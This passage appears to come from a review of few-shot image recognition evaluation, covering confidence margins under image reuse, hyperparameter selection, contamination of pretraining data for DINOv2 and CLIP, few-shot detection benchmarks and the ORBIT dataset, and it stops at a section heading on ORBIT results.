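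In *Worst Case Matters for Few-Shot Recognition*, Fu, Cao and Wu (2022) tested a method that averaged 68.96% over 500 miniImageNet tasks (95% interval 68.07% to 69.85%), but its scores on individual tasks ranged from 37.33% to nearly 100%. They argue that developers should judge methods by their worst tasks, because most users get only one attempt. Two methods had similar averages, 64.3% and 64.9%, but scored 46.7% and 53.4% respectively on their worst 100 of 500 tasks. Part of that gap may come from imperfect reproduction, because the averages came from the original papers and the worst-case scores from new runs.

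Their own method fine-tunes part of the backbone, keeps its features close to the original ones and averages four such models. It raised the worst 1-shot result from 37.6% to 40.5% but only narrowed the spread from 9.9 points to 9.6. Giving the starting method five examples per class instead of one reduced the spread much more, to 6.5 points.

### Drawing the same pictures again

The 50 bird species in the test have about 59 pictures each, or roughly 3,000 in all. Each task uses 105 pictures, so 600 tasks use each picture about 21 times on average. With enough tasks the margin would shrink to almost nothing, but the test would still contain only those 3,000 pictures.

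In *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) call the usual margins "closed" because they apply only to repeats of the experiment on the same data. They also computed "open" margins, using each picture at most once and stopping when the pictures ran out. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of a linear classifier on CLIP features for 5-way tasks with five labelled pictures and 15 queries per class.

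| Test images | Number of pictures | Pictures reused (closed) | No picture reused (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 840 | 79.59 ± 0.52 | 84.00 ± 4.50 |
| Aircraft | 1,500 | 75.79 ± 0.85 | 69.90 ± 5.59 |
| Fungi | 13,463 | 70.86 ± 0.88 | 74.78 ± 1.89 |
| Traffic signs | 39,252 | 82.99 ± 0.87 | 77.02 ± 0.92 |
| Quick sketches | 7,710,295 | 75.79 ± 0.66 | 75.54 ± 0.36 |

A task of this size needs 100 pictures, so the texture collection provides at most eight tasks. Across all collections and methods, the open margins are on average about four times as wide as the closed ones. (The paper's text gives the ratio as 3.8 but reverses it.) On very large collections the usual margin is too wide, because 600 tasks use only a small part of the data.

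MiniImageNet's 12,000 test pictures are enough for 120 such tasks. If scores varied as much from task to task, a margin of ±0.7 over 600 tasks would grow to about ±1.6 over 120, which is larger than many published improvements.

Even the open margins don't account for how much scores would change with new classes. The procedure reuses classes, though never pictures, and the 840 texture pictures come from only seven classes. The choice of classes matters, since Arnold and Sha changed 1-shot scores by about 5 points just by redividing miniImageNet's classes. Neither kind of margin accounts for a change in the type of image, such as from birds to X-rays.

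### Comparing methods on identical tasks

A fairer comparison gives both methods exactly the same tasks and looks at the difference on each one. A task that is hard for one method is usually hard for the other, so much of the spread cancels out:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

On traffic signs, Lafargue and colleagues found a correlation of 0.675 between two methods' accuracies across tasks. If each method's accuracy has a standard deviation of 8.7 points, the 95% margin of error on their average difference over 600 tasks is about ±0.56 points with this correlation and ±0.98 points with no correlation.

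Across 135 comparisons between pairs of methods, open margins gave a conclusive result in 57, the paired test in 94, and the usual closed margins in 114. The paired test failed to confirm 12 of the 114 conclusions from closed margins. Most of the usual conclusions therefore held up, though many of the comparisons were between different backbones, where the gaps can be large.

On traffic signs, a fine-tuned network was significantly better than CLIP with class averages under the usual procedure, but significantly worse in the paired test without reuse. Lafargue and colleagues take this to mean that the dataset happens to favour one method. However, the table shows that accuracy on traffic signs fell by 6 points when they stopped reusing pictures, far more than the margins of error. Without reuse, pictures of rare signs run out first, so the two procedures probably draw different mixes of signs,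 which may explain the reversal.

Readers can pair two methods' scores task by task only if researchers publish the tasks and the accuracy on each one. Average scores from two separate papers aren't enough.

A large enough test can also detect differences too small to matter. In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a gap of 0.85 points between two ways of fine-tuning, which was highly significant overall but which they call negligible in practice. They found no significant difference on six of the ten datasets, supposedly using 600 tasks per dataset. But their effect sizes and p-values are consistent with each other only if there were about 50 tasks per dataset, so a test with all 600 might well have detected some of those differences.

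### How FEWTRANS samples its tasks

Luo, Zhang and colleagues built the FEWTRANS benchmark because pretrained models are commonly tested on only one to three random samples of labelled pictures. With one example per class on EuroSAT's satellite images, they found that a small DINOv2 model's accuracy could range from under 50% to over 80%, depending on the sample. Methods compared on a single sample can therefore rank in almost any order.

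Three samples may be enough when a study averages over many datasets and classes. Bensaid, Ben Ayed and colleagues (2026), in *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, used three samples on each of 11 datasets, and their overall average varied by at most 0.2 points between samples. Someone with one small task can't expect the same stability.

For FEWTRANS, Luo, Zhang and colleagues chose ten datasets from more than 40 candidates, including textures, sketches, satellite images, fungi and plant diseases. They dropped datasets that are easy for modern models, those with many wrong labels, and those without natural class names, which CLIP needs. Most tasks have 2 to 15 classes, and the number of examples varies between classes but never exceeds ten. Every method is tested on the same 600 tasks per dataset.

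### Settings that need labels nobody has

Researchers usually use a validation set to choose fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rates and the number of passes through the training pictures (epochs), but someone with five labelled pictures doesn't have a validation set.

The practice continues in *LAMP* (2026), which reports results for 1 to 16 examples per class but doesn't count labelled validation images towards that number. An earlier and worse practice was to choose settings on the test set itself, which *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier* (2020) says researchers often did.

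Tuning a method's settings for each task can change which method wins. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) describes earlier evidence that leading methods for adapting CLIP beat a linear classifier only after such tuning on a large validation set. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses a stricter protocol with no validation images and fixes settings in advance, at values such as those recommended in a method's official code.

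Fixed settings don't suit every task, however. When Luo, Zhang and colleagues looked for the best settings on ten 1-shot EuroSAT tasks, the best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40, and the best backbone learning rate varied 25-fold. Some of this variation is probably luck, since the top result among many candidates is often partly due to chance. But the settings clearly matter, because accuracy on a single task ranged from around 20% to more than 60% depending on them.

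Cross-validation is the standard way to choose settings without a validation set. It splits the labelled pictures into parts (folds), trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each part. With one example per class, there is nothing to split. With five, 5-fold cross-validation trains on four per class, and the best settings for four may differ from those for five. Luo, Zhang and colleagues found that cross-validation chose worse settings than those that worked best on average for the dataset, especially with few examples.

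*Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) used cross-validation with as few as four labelled images in total, and accuracy was mostly within 10% of what a large validation set gave. A gap of that size may be acceptable to a user, but it is larger than most differences between competing methods.

The problem is much smaller for simple methods. Bensaid and colleagues train a linear classifier on frozen features, which has a single best solution and needs no learning rate or number of epochs. It has only two settings, and they use the same values for all datasets. Choosing these values without looking at the dataset under test lowered scores by at most 0.5 points on average.

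### Averaging over a grid of settings

Instead of searching for the best settings, FEWTRANS tries many and combines the results. Luo, Zhang and colleagues first find settings that work well on a separate dataset. They then build a grid around them, with each learning rate also multiplied and divided by five. For the number of epochs, they add ten to the best value and take one third, two thirds and all of the total, so 30 becomes about 13, 27 and 40. They train one classifier for every combination and average the scores:

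S(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ(x)

Here x is a query picture, gᵢ(x) is the list of class scores from the classifier with the i-th combination, and N is the number of combinations. The picture goes to the class with the highest average score. The paper gives the size of the grid as nine combinations in one place and 27 in another.

The table compares this with nine single combinations, averaged over 50 one-shot tasks. Accuracies are in per cent.

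| Dataset | Worst combination | Average of the nine | Best combination | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 42.5 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 70.7 |
| Aircraft | 60.5 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 63.3 |

Averaging the predictions doesn't require knowing which combination is best, and on EuroSAT it came within 0.3 points of the best one, even though three of the nine scored below 46%. Results were stable whether neighbouring learning rates in the grid differed by a factor of 3, 5 or 10.

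Luo, Zhang and colleagues admit that they have no proof that averaging always comes close to the best settings. The grid also has to include good settings. They say the procedure rightly penalises methods that are sensitive to their settings, but the correlation between sensitivity and the penalty is only 0.38, so sensitivity explains about a seventh of the variation in the penalty.

On aircraft, the averaged predictions beat every individual combination. A FEWTRANS score is therefore the accuracy of a group of classifiers, and a user who trains only one may get lower accuracy. FEWTRANS also doesn't test queries that differ in kind from the labelled pictures, which its paper lists as future work.

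### Estimating accuracy on one's own task

Even with good settings, users still don't know how accurate their own system is. Shimabucoro, Hospedales and Gouk (2023), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested whether users can estimate this from the support set alone. For each 5-way 5-shot task, they estimated accuracy from the 25 labelled pictures and compared the estimate with accuracy measured on a much larger query set.

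They tried four procedures. The hold-out method sets some pictures aside for testing. Five-fold cross-validation tests on a fifth of the pictures at a time, and leave-one-out tests on one at a time. Bootstrapping draws 25 pictures at random, with repeats allowed, then trains on those and tests on the ones not drawn. The table gives the results for Prototypical Networks on miniImageNet, where the true accuracy averaged 66.1%.

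| Procedure | Average estimate | Average error on a single task |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-out | 63.7% | 16.6 points |
| 5-fold cross-validation | 64.0% | 9.0 points |
| Leave-one-out | 51.7% | 16.1 points |
| Bootstrapping | 37.7% | 26.5 points |

Five-fold cross-validation was best, but its average error was still large, at 9 points. Shimabucoro and colleagues report that even the best combination of method and procedure was off by more than 10 points about half the time.

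Leave-one-out did badly because removing one picture leaves its class with four examples while the others have five, so the test picture always belongs to the smallest class. For MAML on miniImageNet, its accuracy estimates averaged 17%, below the 20% expected from guessing, when the true accuracy was 60%.

Splitting the pictures in a better way could do little to reduce the error. If a system's true accuracy is 66%, the share it gets right among 25 independent pictures will be off by about 7.6 points on average, because 25 is a small sample. For tasks from miniImageNet, quoting the benchmark average would be more accurate than cross-validation. Fu and colleagues found a spread of 8.1 points for Prototypical Networks on 5-shot tasks, which implies an average error of about 6.5 points. But using the benchmark average works only when the new task comes from the same family as the benchmark's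 tasks.

One way around counting right and wrong answers is to use the distances between features. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, assume that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of features. For two classes with the same spread σ in every direction and centres a distance r apart, the error rate is

P(error) = 1 − Φ(r / 2σ)

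where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The difficulty is that a few pictures make the centres look too far apart. With k examples per class and d features, the squared distance comes out too large by 2dσ²/k on average. For 512 features and five examples, that is about 205σ². If the true distance is 4σ, the estimate is nearly 15σ, and a real error rate of 2.3% looks like zero.

After correcting for this, Bendou and colleagues predicted accuracy better than cross-validation did when there were ten or fewer examples per class. Their estimates still varied a lot and were less reliable on hard tasks and unfamiliar kinds of image, where users most need them.

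### With 25 labelled pictures

Suppose a user has five pictures of each of five classes, and cross-validation gets 17 of the 25 right, or 68%. If we treat the answers as independent, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 83%. The system is clearly better than guessing, but the user can't tell whether it is right half the time or four times in five. Accuracy on a single class is even less certain, since getting all five pictures right is compatible with a true accuracy of 55%.

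The same pictures are of little use for choosing between similar methods, because each picture changes the score by 4 points. To pass a conventional significance test, one method would have to get at least six more pictures right than the other, even if it also got right every picture the other did. Shimabucoro and colleagues used the support set to choose among five methods for each miniImageNet task. Their best selection procedure reached 64.3%, less than the 66.1% from using Prototypical Networks every time. On CIFAR-FS, choosing for each task beat the best single method by about a point.

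Tuning one setting within a method worked somewhat better. Using 5-fold cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularize a linear classifier's weights raised accuracy from 59.4% to 62.1% on miniImageNet and from 71.2% to 72.9% on CIFAR-FS. On Meta-Album, accuracy fell by 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

Estimating accuracy reliably takes more labels. If a system is about 66% accurate, a user who checks 90 of its answers on new pictures will know its accuracy to within about 10 points. Getting within 5 points takes about 350 checks.

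## Do large pretrained models make the problem go away?

Most of the networks described so far trained on a benchmark's own base classes, which for miniImageNet means 38,400 pictures of 64 classes. Someone building a recognition system today would usually start from a backbone already trained on millions of pictures. Systems with such a backbone make almost no errors on miniImageNet, but the improvement is much smaller on harder kinds of image and barely noticeable on chest X-rays.

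### MiniImageNet scores with pretrained backbones

In *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2022) took an existing pretrained backbone and trained it further as a Prototypical Network on practice tasks. For unfamiliar kinds of test images, they also fine-tuned it on each task's support set.

Their default backbone was ViT-small, a vision transformer that cuts a picture into patches and relates them to one another. It had been pretrained on ImageNet without labels using DINO, a method that trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same picture.

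This system scored 98.0% on 5-shot miniImageNet tasks. The same network without pretraining scored only 49.1%, since such transformers need far more pictures than the base classes provide. The practice tasks added only one percentage point, as the pretrained network scored 97.0% without them. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) likewise reports that CLIP, with no further training, could beat the best specialised few-shot methods of the time.

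The table shows how scores have moved since then. All figures are 5-way accuracies on miniImageNet, in per cent.

| System | Pictures used for pretraining | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAFIC, ViT-small (2026) | miniImageNet's base classes | 77.71 | 90.35 |
| Hu and colleagues, ViT-small (2022) | ImageNet | 93.1 | 98.0 |
| Hu and colleagues, ViT-base (2022) | ImageNet | 95.3 | 98.4 |
| EfficientFSL, ViT-small (2026) | ImageNet | 97.40 | 99.05 |
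| EfficientFSL, ViT-base (2026) | ImageNet-21K, a larger version | 98.34 | 99.12 |

*EfficientFSL* (Liao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) freezes the pretrained transformer and trains a small add-on that picks out useful features from its layers. It also moves each class average towards the query images, which accounts for 2.4 points of the best 1-shot score.

Miao, Talavera and colleagues (2026) introduced DAFIC in *Depth-guided Geometric Adaptation for Few-shot Image Classification*. They trained their backbone only on the base classes, but gave it estimates of how far away each part of a picture is, which help separate an object from its background. Another model, trained on a large outside dataset, produced these estimates, so even DAFIC's score depends partly on outside data. The best earlier system in their comparison used no depth estimates and scored 74.28% with one example.

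DAFIC and the smaller EfficientFSL system both use ViT-small, yet DAFIC misclassifies 22% of the 1-shot queries and EfficientFSL misclassifies less than 3%. Their methods differ, but the difference in pretraining images probably explains most of the gap.

### The test classes are in the pretraining data

The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including all 100 in miniImageNet. A backbone pretrained on it has therefore been trained on well over a thousand images each of golden retrievers and school buses. Its training data also includes most of miniImageNet's test images. ImageNet's validation and test sets together have only 150 images per class, so most of miniImageNet's 600 images per class must come from the training set.

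Liao and colleagues say their training and test classes do not overlap. This is true of the few-shot training, but the backbone was pretrained on classes that overlap with the test classes. When a task uses five classes the backbone has already learned, the support images mostly serve to pick out which of its learned classes apply.

Pretraining without labels doesn't remove this advantage. Hu and colleagues point out that DINO is trained without labels, so no labels leak into the test. But without any practice tasks, the DINO backbone scored 97.0% on 5-shot tasks and a ViT-small pretrained with labels scored 98.8%, so the labels added less than two points.

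They also argue that overlap matters when researchers compare meta-learning algorithms, but not when the aim is to build a good classifier quickly from a few labels. This is reasonable if the user wants to recognise dogs and buses, because the downloaded backbone will have been trained on those too, but less so if the user wants to recognise a new product or a rare disease, since pictures of these are unlikely to be in any pretraining data.

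Only part of the improvement comes from having seen the test images. On CIFAR-FS, whose tiny images come from a different collection, the same pretrained ViT-small reached 92.5% in 5-shot tasks after training on practice tasks, against 70.2% for a ResNet-18 without pretraining. That training added 13 points on CIFAR-FS and one point on miniImageNet.

The high scores also make miniImageNet less useful for comparing methods. With the pretrained ViT-small, Prototypical Networks beat MetaOptNet by only 0.9 points on 1-shot miniImageNet tasks but by 10.9 points on CIFAR-FS.

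Hu and colleagues also tested their system on the four collections that Guo and colleagues assembled in 2019. The table compares its percentage accuracy on 5-way tasks with that of an older method, which fine-tunes the whole of a ResNet-10 trained on miniImageNet.

| Test images | ResNet-10, 5 examples | Pretrained ViT-small, 5 examples | ResNet-10, 50 examples | Pretrained ViT-small, 50 examples |
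|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 89.3 | 93.0 | 97.7 | 99.2 |
| Satellite images | 79.1 | 86.0 | 90.9 | 95.4 |
| Skin lesions | 48.1 | 50.1 | 66.5 | 73.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 26.0 | 27.3 | 35.5 | 41.4 |

With five examples per class, the pretrained transformer gained only 3.5 points on average. Even that figure may be slightly too high, because Hu and colleagues chose the learning rate for each collection using five extra labelled tasks. A system that is right 98% of the time on miniImageNet was right 27% of the time on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 20%. With 50 examples, the gains rose to 7 points on skin lesions and 6 on X-rays, so a better backbone helps on unfamiliar images once there are enough labels to adapt it.

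### The datasets behind DINOv2

Newer backbones are trained on far more than ImageNet, but those images are not a neutral sample of the world. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes its image collection in unusual detail.

They began with over a billion pictures from the web and kept those that resembled pictures in established datasets. For each picture in a large dataset, they took the web pictures with the most similar features. For small datasets, they sorted the web pictures into 100,000 groups and drew up to 10,000 pictures from each group that matched more than three of the dataset's pictures. They kept at most a million web pictures per small dataset.

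The small datasets included ones of birds, aircraft, flowers, textures, food, pets and cars, all common few-shot tests. The flower dataset's training split has 1,020 pictures, ten of each of its 102 species, and Oquab and colleagues used them to find a million similar pictures. Since the split covers every species, every class in a few-shot task on this dataset is one they searched for.

DINOv2's training set leaves out web pictures that are near-copies of test images. But it includes the full version of ImageNet unchanged, all 14 million pictures, so DINOv2 was trained on miniImageNet's test classes too. ImageNet and the web pictures that resemble it make up 79% of the 142 million training pictures.

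Fungi, plant diseases, satellite images and quick sketches are not on the list, so they make a fairer test of DINOv2. (Whether CIFAR-100 is on it is unclear, because two tables in the paper disagree.)

### What is known about CLIP

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned web pictures. Its 98.1% on miniImageNet doesn't show that overlap with ImageNet matters little. Hu and colleagues read it that way because they believed CLIP had trained on YFCC, a collection without that overlap, but Luo, Zhang and colleagues, who built the FEWTRANS benchmark, list a different training set. A web collection that large will in any case include many pictures of the kinds of things miniImageNet tests, such as dogs and buses.

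Researchers who study overlap often look for copies of individual pictures. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) puts the overlap between ImageNet's test and training images at 1.54% by one measure and 1.95% by another. Removing copies makes a test cleaner, but the model may still have trained on other pictures of the same classes.

CLIP offers a more direct way to find out whether a model already knows a class, because it can classify pictures without any examples. It has one network for pictures and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar features. To classify a picture x, it compares the picture with the name of each class k and picks the best match:

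ŷ = argmaxₖ cos(f(x), g(nameₖ))

Here f is the image network, g is the text network and cos is the cosine similarity. If CLIP does well given only the class names, it must have learned the classes during pretraining.

### Where more pretraining helps

On FEWTRANS tasks, random guessing is right about 17% of the time on average. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for three backbones of similar size. iBOT learned without labels from the standard ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, using a method that DINOv2 builds on. The second column shows whether Oquab and colleagues used each dataset to find pictures for DINOv2.

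| Dataset | Used to find pictures for DINOv2 | iBOT, fine-tuned | DINOv2-base, fine-tuned | CLIP, names only | CLIP, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | No | 69.7 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 80.4 |
| Textures | Yes | 74.9 | 82.6 | 73.0 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unclear | 89.6 | 93.0 | 92.9 | 94.9 |
| Flowers | Yes | 93.6 | 99.9 | 86.3 | 96.9 |
| Human actions | No | 89.1 | 93.9 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
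| Satellite images | No | 89.1 | 87.7 | 64.4 | 88.5 |
| Quick sketches | No | 69.9 | 79.6 | 57.4 | 76.5 |
| Fungi | No | 60.8 | 74.9 | 38.7 | 54.8 |
| Plant diseases | No | 86.3 | 91.8 | 46.0 | 77.2 |
| Aircraft | Yes | 56.7 | 70.3 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| Average | | 78.0 | 85.3 | 69.1 | 82.7 |

On CIFAR-100, CLIP scored 92.9% from the class names alone, and labelled images added only two points. A high few-shot score on that dataset is therefore weak evidence that a model can learn from examples. On plant diseases, labelled images added 31 points, so CLIP had much more left to learn.

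Luo, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the amount of pretraining data matters more than how a model is trained on it. Five models with different designs and training methods, all pretrained on the standard ImageNet, averaged between 77.4% and 78.0%. Only an older ResNet-50 did much worse, at 68.9%. A ResNet-101 pretrained on 14 million ImageNet pictures reached 79.5%, and even the small version of DINOv2 reached 82.8%.

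DINOv2-base beat CLIP on average with about a third as many training images, so the number of images isn't the only thing that matters. Extra data also didn't help on every dataset. On satellite images, the five ImageNet models scored between 86.4% and 89.1%, and neither DINOv2 nor CLIP beat the best of them. Apparently, even a large number of photos taken from the ground teaches a network little about how land looks from orbit.

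DINOv2's lead over iBOT averaged 9.2 points on the datasets that Oquab and colleagues had used to find similar pictures (textures, flowers and aircraft) and 7.1 points on the six they had not used. Its largest lead, 14.1 points, was on fungi, one of those six. So the search for similar pictures can't be the main reason for DINOv2's high scores. The full version of ImageNet probably helped with fungi, because it covers many more plants, animals and fungi than the standard version. The ResNet-101 pretrained on the full version scored 67.9% on fungi, 7 points more than iBOT.

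### The choice of adaptation method

The method of adapting a pretrained model mattered much less than the choice of model. Luo, Zhang and colleagues compared eight ways of adjusting CLIP's image network to a task, from fine-tuning every weight to training small added parts. All eight averaged between 81.0% and 82.3%. A linear classifier on frozen features was clearly worse, at 77.2%. The averages of different pretrained models ranged over 16 points when all were fine-tuned the same way.

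Full fine-tuning had the lowest average of the eight, although Luo, Zhang and colleagues elsewhere describe it as consistently better than the lighter methods. It is surprising that it works at all, since it adjusts tens of millions of weights using a few dozen pictures. The researchers suggest that it avoids overfitting by staying close to the pretrained weights. They found that it moved each layer's weights by a distance of only 0.01 to 0.07, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 for LoRA, which trains small added matrices.

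The averages are nearly tied, but on fungi, full fine-tuning scored 58.9% and the best of the eight methods scored 64.5%. As with the older meta-learning methods, the choice of method matters more on unfamiliar pictures.

### CLIP and the names of fungi

CLIP's worst result in the table is on fungi, where it scored 54.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 74.9% for DINOv2-base. Luo, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the species' Latin names, such as *Agaricus cupreobrunneus*, which rarely appear in web captions, so CLIP's text network provides no useful information about what the species look like. The plant disease names combine common words in rare ways, as in "cedar apple rust leaf".

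As evidence, they report that datasets with rarer names gained more from fine-tuning, with a rank correlation of −0.881 between name frequency and gain. The reported p-value implies that this correlation rests on only eight datasets. Rare names also tend to go with rare pictures, so the correlation doesn't show whether CLIP lacks the words or the visual knowledge.

When they fine-tuned only CLIP's image network, with an ordinary classifier that used no class names, it scored 58.9% on fungi, 4 points better than with the names but still 16 points behind DINOv2-base. Using the names therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gap on fungi. On plant diseases, leaving them out raised accuracy from 77.2% to 83.7%, which closed nearly half of the gap.

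*FungiTastic* reports a similar result. CLIP's score on rare species was less than half of DINOv2's, although both models used only averaged image features.

The aircraft results don't fit the account at all. Luo, Zhang and colleagues list aircraft labels such as "707-320" as another kind of name that lacks context for CLIP. But CLIP reached 69.2% accuracy from those names alone, and using them raised its fine-tuned accuracy from 70.7% to 78.8%. Perhaps people who photograph aircraft often put the model number in the caption. If so, a name's usefulness depends on whether it appears beside suitable pictures on the web, however odd it looks.

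### New classes without examples

CLIP recognizes classes from their names, so developers can adapt it to some classes and then use it on others for which they have no pictures. Several methods for this learn a few artificial words to put before every class name. Luo, Zhang and colleagues tested six methods designed for adapting CLIP and three kinds of plain fine-tuning. The table gives average accuracies over the ten datasets, in per cent.

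| Method | Classes with labelled pictures | New classes, names only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without adaptation | 69.1 | 69.3 |
| CoOp | 80.1 | 66.8 |
| ProGrad | 80.2 | 67.6 |
| VPT | 80.5 | 67.8 |
| MaPLe | 81.1 | 68.1 |
| KgCoOp | 81.2 | 68.7 |
| CoCoOp | 81.5 | 64.4 |
| Fine-tuning, image network | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| Fine-tuning, text network | 83.8 | 71.2 |
| Fine-tuning, both networks | 82.7 | 71.3 |

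All six special methods improved CLIP on the classes they had trained on but made it worse on new ones. CoCoOp did best of the six on the trained classes and worst on the new ones, scoring 21.8% on new fungi, compared with 39.3% for CLIP without adaptation. Plain fine-tuning improved CLIP on both the trained and the new classes.

Some of these methods' developers had reported gains on new classes, using an older set of benchmarks that Luo, Zhang and colleagues criticise as easy and close to ImageNet. The improvement clearly didn't carry over, even though every method started from the same large pretrained model. One exception was on new satellite classes, where MaPLe scored 77.1% and unadapted CLIP 69.7%.

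### Finding objects as well as naming them

Object detection is harder because a system has to draw a box around each object as well as name it. Researchers score it with mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards both accurate boxes and correct names. Some few-shot detection benchmarks now use images that are much less like everyday photographs than those in miniImageNet.

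Qiu, Geng and colleagues (2026) report on one such competition in *The Second Challenge on Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection at NTIRE 2026*. The test images showed underwater scenes, car parks from above and damaged cars. If m₁, m₅ and m₁₀ are the average mAP with one, five and ten examples per class, a team's score was

2m₁ + m₅ + m₁₀

with a maximum of 400. In the main track, teams could use any pretrained model, and the winner scored 217.21. In a second track, the rules limited the training data to COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the winner scored 134.31. Dividing by four gives weighted averages of about 54 and 34 mAP.

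Even in the restricted track, the winning team got some of its training data from large pretrained models. It used an image generator to make underwater pictures and a vision-language model to label them.

Extra examples made little difference to the winner of the main track. It scored 59.23 on car parks with one, five or ten examples, which suggests that it didn't use the examples there. On underwater scenes it rose from 57.04 with one example to 58.08 with ten. The winner of the restricted track gained 8 to 15 points on each dataset. The stronger main-track system had mostly already learned what cars and sea creatures look like, and the organisers acknowledge that it is hard to trace everything such models have learned.

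The winning team also found that its detector located most objects correctly but often gave them the wrong name, because it still had trouble telling similar things apart. To correct this, the team used Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose language model that accepts images, as a few-shot classifier. It gave the model each test picture along with example pictures of every candidate class and asked which classes were present. The published score is for the whole system, so it doesn't measure how well Qwen3-VL learns a new class from examples.

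Roboflow100-VL is a broader benchmark, with 100 detection datasets. In *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*, Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a large pretrained detector on it, first giving the detector only class names, then using their own method to fine-tune it on ten examples per class. The table gives the mAP.

| Kind of image | Names only | Ten examples |
|---|---|---|
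| Plants and animals | 27.9 | 45.9 |
| Aerial | 21.5 | 41.5 |
| Sports | 13.3 | 36.2 |
| Industrial | 10.3 | 46.7 |
| Documents | 9.2 | 38.9 |
| Medical | 2.1 | 25.8 |
| Other | 17.5 | 47.2 |
| Average | 15.7 | 41.9 |

On ODinW-13, an older and smaller set of 13 datasets, the same detector scored 55.3 from names alone and 68.6 with ten examples. An estimate of its performance on medical images based only on these scores would be far too high.

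A pretrained detector that scores low when given only object names doesn't always score low after training. Scores on industrial images started below those on plants and animals and ended slightly above them. Scores on medical images started near zero and stayed the lowest. A pretrained detector can therefore be a good starting point even for objects it doesn't recognise, provided that its features suit the images.

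The two strongest systems also ranked differently across the benchmarks. SAM3, a large model that finds and outlines objects from a description, scored 3 points higher than the method of Yu and colleagues on ODinW-13 with ten examples, but 6 points lower on Roboflow100-VL. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Yu and colleagues chose their final version using a separate set of labelled validation pictures, while SAM3's was chosen in a different way.

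### Narrowness in the pretraining data

If pretraining had made backbones general, extra training on related pictures would no longer matter much. An experiment by Hu and colleagues on Meta-Dataset tests this. They trained the same pretrained ViT-small further on practice tasks, either from ImageNet alone or from eight datasets, and in both cases fine-tuned it on each test task. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

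| Test images | Practice on ImageNet only | Practice on eight collections |
|---|---|---|
| Fungi | 54.8 | 74.2 |
| Aircraft | 76.8 | 88.3 |
| Omniglot | 80.7 | 91.8 |
| Birds | 85.0 | 91.0 |
| Flowers | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Traffic signs (never in practice) | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MSCOCO (never in practice) | 62.6 | 62.6 |

Further training on other species of fungus added 19 points, even though the backbone had already trained on over a million pictures. Further training on the eight collections added almost nothing for traffic signs and everyday objects, which were not among them. Same-domain training therefore still helps, except where pretraining has already covered the subject well, as with flowers.

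A single pretrained network can do very well on one dataset and poorly on another, even when the task format stays the same. *Unifying Contrastive and Generative Objectives for Visual Understanding and Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports 5-way 5-shot results for a CLIP model on 14 datasets. The model scored 94.3% on ImageNet classes, 82.1% on satellite images, 78.2% on dog breeds and 42.9% on identifying the country where a photograph was taken.

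Large pretrained models have largely solved the few-shot problem for common objects in ordinary photographs, and a high miniImageNet score is now a fair sign that a model can recognize such objects from a few examples. For other subjects, accuracy depends on whether the pretraining data included similar pictures, which is harder to check than miniImageNet's list of 64 base classes. Oquab and colleagues published their list of source datasets, but OpenAI has never released the pictures used to train CLIP.

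## How do few-shot methods fare on data gathered for real use?

Most pictures in the tests so far came from the web or from collections that researchers assembled to compare models. People tend to post photographs that show something clearly. Someone who needs a recognition system has to use the pictures their own camera takes, which may be dark, blurred or cluttered.

*ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) is a few-shot benchmark built around people who are blind or have low vision, who often want a phone to recognise their own belongings, such as their keys or white cane. No general model can identify a particular person's keys without examples of them, so the owner has to teach the phone with a few.

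### Videos of people's own belongings

Seventy-seven blind or low-vision people contributed 3,822 phone videos of 486 objects. For clean videos, they put the object alone on a clear surface, kept one hand beside it as a guide, and slowly drew the phone back towards their shoulder. For cluttered videos, they filmed the object among other things, for example where they would normally keep it. Many frames are blurred or badly lit, or show only part of the object.

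The benchmark splits its data by person instead of by class. After merging the data of some collectors who had filmed very few objects, the team used 44 people for training, 6 for validation and 17 for testing. Each test task contains all of one person's objects, with a minimum of five and an average of about nine. Two people's keys count as different objects, so the same kinds of object appear in both training and testing.

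In the main test, the owner's clean videos form the support set and every frame of the cluttered videos is a query. People would probably use such a phone in the same way, teaching it an object on an empty table and later using it to find that object on a messy one. Although each object has only a few support videos, the team took eight clips of eight frames from each, so an object with six videos supplies 384 frames, most of them very similar.

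The main score is frame accuracy. If V is the number of test videos, it is

frame accuracy = (1/V) Σᵥ (correctly labelled frames in video v) / (all frames in video v)

The object is out of view in about 5% of the frames, which limits the best possible score to 95.3%.

### Results on ORBIT

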